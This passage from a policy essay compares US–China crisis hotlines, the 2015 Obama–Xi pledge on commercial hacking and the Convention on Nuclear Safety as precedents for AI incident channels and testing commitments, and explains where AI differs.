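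The seatbelt argument also depends on the hotline changing American behaviour, and there is little evidence that it has. The United States flew surveillance missions before the defence link existed and continued them when China did not answer. In the example, if the Americans fly 1,000 missions regardless, refusing to talk raises the number of fights from 0.05 to 0.1 a year. Refusing to talk helps China only if fear of an uncontrolled crisis keeps some American aircraft away. Chinese strategists may believe it does, since some of their writings treat crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power.

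Chinese officials could suspect that an incident channel would let the United States race ahead with dangerous models as long as it notified Beijing whenever one escaped. The channel might even make the race look responsible. This worry is reasonable. It concerns how fast and how carefully American laboratories develop their models, so a promise to test those models would partly answer it.

The call that China accepted in 2020 gives some grounds for hope. According to Ruhl, Milley told his Chinese counterpart that if the United States were going to attack, "I'm going to call you ahead of time". China wanted that information because it feared for its own safety. China declined a call in 2023, when the Americans wanted to explain why they had shot down a Chinese balloon. Two calls are very weak evidence, but if this difference explains China's responses, China would be more likely to take a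 warning that a rogue AI system was attacking its power stations than a call to explain an American military drone.

China has often negotiated new crisis mechanisms soon after refusing to use the old ones. The talks that led to the presidential phone link began after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. China's agreement to an AI channel in September 2026 is therefore weak evidence that anyone will answer it in an emergency.

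### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The promise did not cover spying for national security. They also agreed that the two governments would respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and review those responses at a twice-yearly dialogue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

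The ban limited conduct instead of prescribing a procedure, but it was an equal promise with very unequal effects. When Obama announced it, he said the American government did not engage in this kind of theft (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015). By his account, the promise required a change from China but none from the United States.

Outsiders could measure what happened next, which is unusual for such a promise. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Of these, 182 were in American networks. FireEye documented more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016 (FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016)). In June 2016, security executives and government advisers said that China seemed to be keeping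 its word (Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016)).

Much of the fall came before the agreement, however. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* reports more than 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen just before the agreement and a handful afterwards. If "a handful" means five, about two-thirds of the decline preceded the agreement.

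FireEye offers several other causes. Xi was bringing the military's hackers under central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain. Published investigations exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in 2013. The United States charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, about when the decline began, and was openly preparing sanctions in September 2015. Some American officials credited the decline to this mixture of threats and diplomacy, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

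Xi's promise cannot have started the decline, but it may have prolonged it. A FireEye employee reported in Lawfare that the targeting of Western companies' genetic research dropped dramatically after September 2015, but acknowledged that Chinese groups might simply have become harder to detect. Another expert told The Christian Science Monitor that FireEye's sample was too small to show a rise or a fall. The effect of the promise is also hard to separate from that of the threat of sanctions, because Xi made the promise within days of hearing about the threat.

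The improvement did not last. In December 2018, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with stealing secrets from companies around the world and said China had broken its 2015 commitment. Even so, the United States could check whether China was keeping its promise because the evidence was in US companies' networks.

### The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is the nearest civilian parallel to a duty to test AI models, because it requires a safety assessment before a land-based civil nuclear power plant starts operating. Both the United States and China belong to it. Governments negotiated it after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, when Western countries were especially worried about Soviet-designed reactors.

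Every member of the Convention on Nuclear Safety must maintain a body of safety law and a regulator that is effectively separate from anyone who promotes nuclear power. It must also have each plant's safety assessed before the plant starts operating and throughout its life. These basic duties are the same for a country with 100 reactors and a country building its first. The convention sets principles rather than detailed engineering standards, so each state writes and applies its own rules.

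Unlike a purely private testing clause, the convention also requires each member to submit a report, at least every three years, on how it has carried out its duties. Other members read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a review meeting. These discussions are confidential, though many governments publish their reports. Members disclose their methods and some of their problems without giving foreign inspectors the right to enter a plant.

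Most members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety take part in its peer reviews, but the reviews have limited power over a state that ignores their advice. Japan had belonged to the convention for more than 15 years by the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011. Its nuclear regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the convention requires regulation to be kept separate from promotion. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry later blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. The peer reviews had not persuaded Japan to make its regulator more independent, but the accident led it to do so in 2012.

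Some members wanted stricter common rules. Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring plants to be able to prevent long-term contamination of their surroundings, an aim that would have applied to existing plants as well as new ones. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. In this case, a leading nuclear power preferred a procedure that left each state to apply its own rules.

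The United States and China could borrow the reports and written questions. Each could describe how it tests AI models without disclosing any model's scores. But peer review would work poorly between two rivals, because either government could dismiss almost anything the other said as an attack by an enemy. In a large group, criticism from Canada or Finland is difficult to dismiss that way.

### How AI differs from these cases

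States kept their promises best when the other side could see a breach. A captain could tell when a Soviet ship came too close, and an American company could sometimes find a Chinese hacker in its network. Private AI tests are more like the safeguards of 1971 or the missile targets of 1998, about which outsiders learned almost nothing. The success of the Incidents at Sea Agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether states would keep a promise to run tests in secret.

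Governments also controlled most of the weapons and ships in the earlier cases, but private companies build most frontier models. An admiral could punish a pilot, while the American government has no general power to make a company test a model. Open-weight models are even harder to control. The fishing boats that harassed American ships are an imperfect parallel to private companies, since at least some of them acted under official direction.

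Messages on the 1963 hotline did not help the Soviet Union build better warheads, but a detailed warning about an AI system could help a rival's developers or reveal a lead that is only months long. AI companies also compete for customers, so the sender risks commercial as well as military secrets. Senders therefore have more reason to stay silent than they did on the older hotlines.

The nuclear agreements concerned dangers that both governments already understood, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. Elmgren and Koh point out in their proposal for an incident channel that American and Chinese officials have no shared definition of an AI incident. No AI accident has yet frightened those officials as much as the missile crisis frightened the two leaders. If each side believes the other is exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down, an equal procedure will have much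 less support than the hotline did.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. A nuclear plant operates for decades, so a report every three years can still describe the same machine. AI developers may release several generations of models in three years, and a review of last year's tests could concern products nobody uses any more. A 24-hour deadline for replying to a call might suit a dispute over a seized drone, but an AI agent could spread through thousands of computers before anyone replied.

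The American–Chinese cases may be too pessimistic a guide to some AI emergencies. Many of them involved American forces near China or disputes over Taiwan, where one side wanted the other to leave. If criminals stole a model and used it against hospitals in both countries, either government could help stop the attack without conceding a territorial claim. The old hotlines were never clearly tested in that kind of emergency, so their record is weaker evidence about it than about the military confrontations in which China refused to talk.
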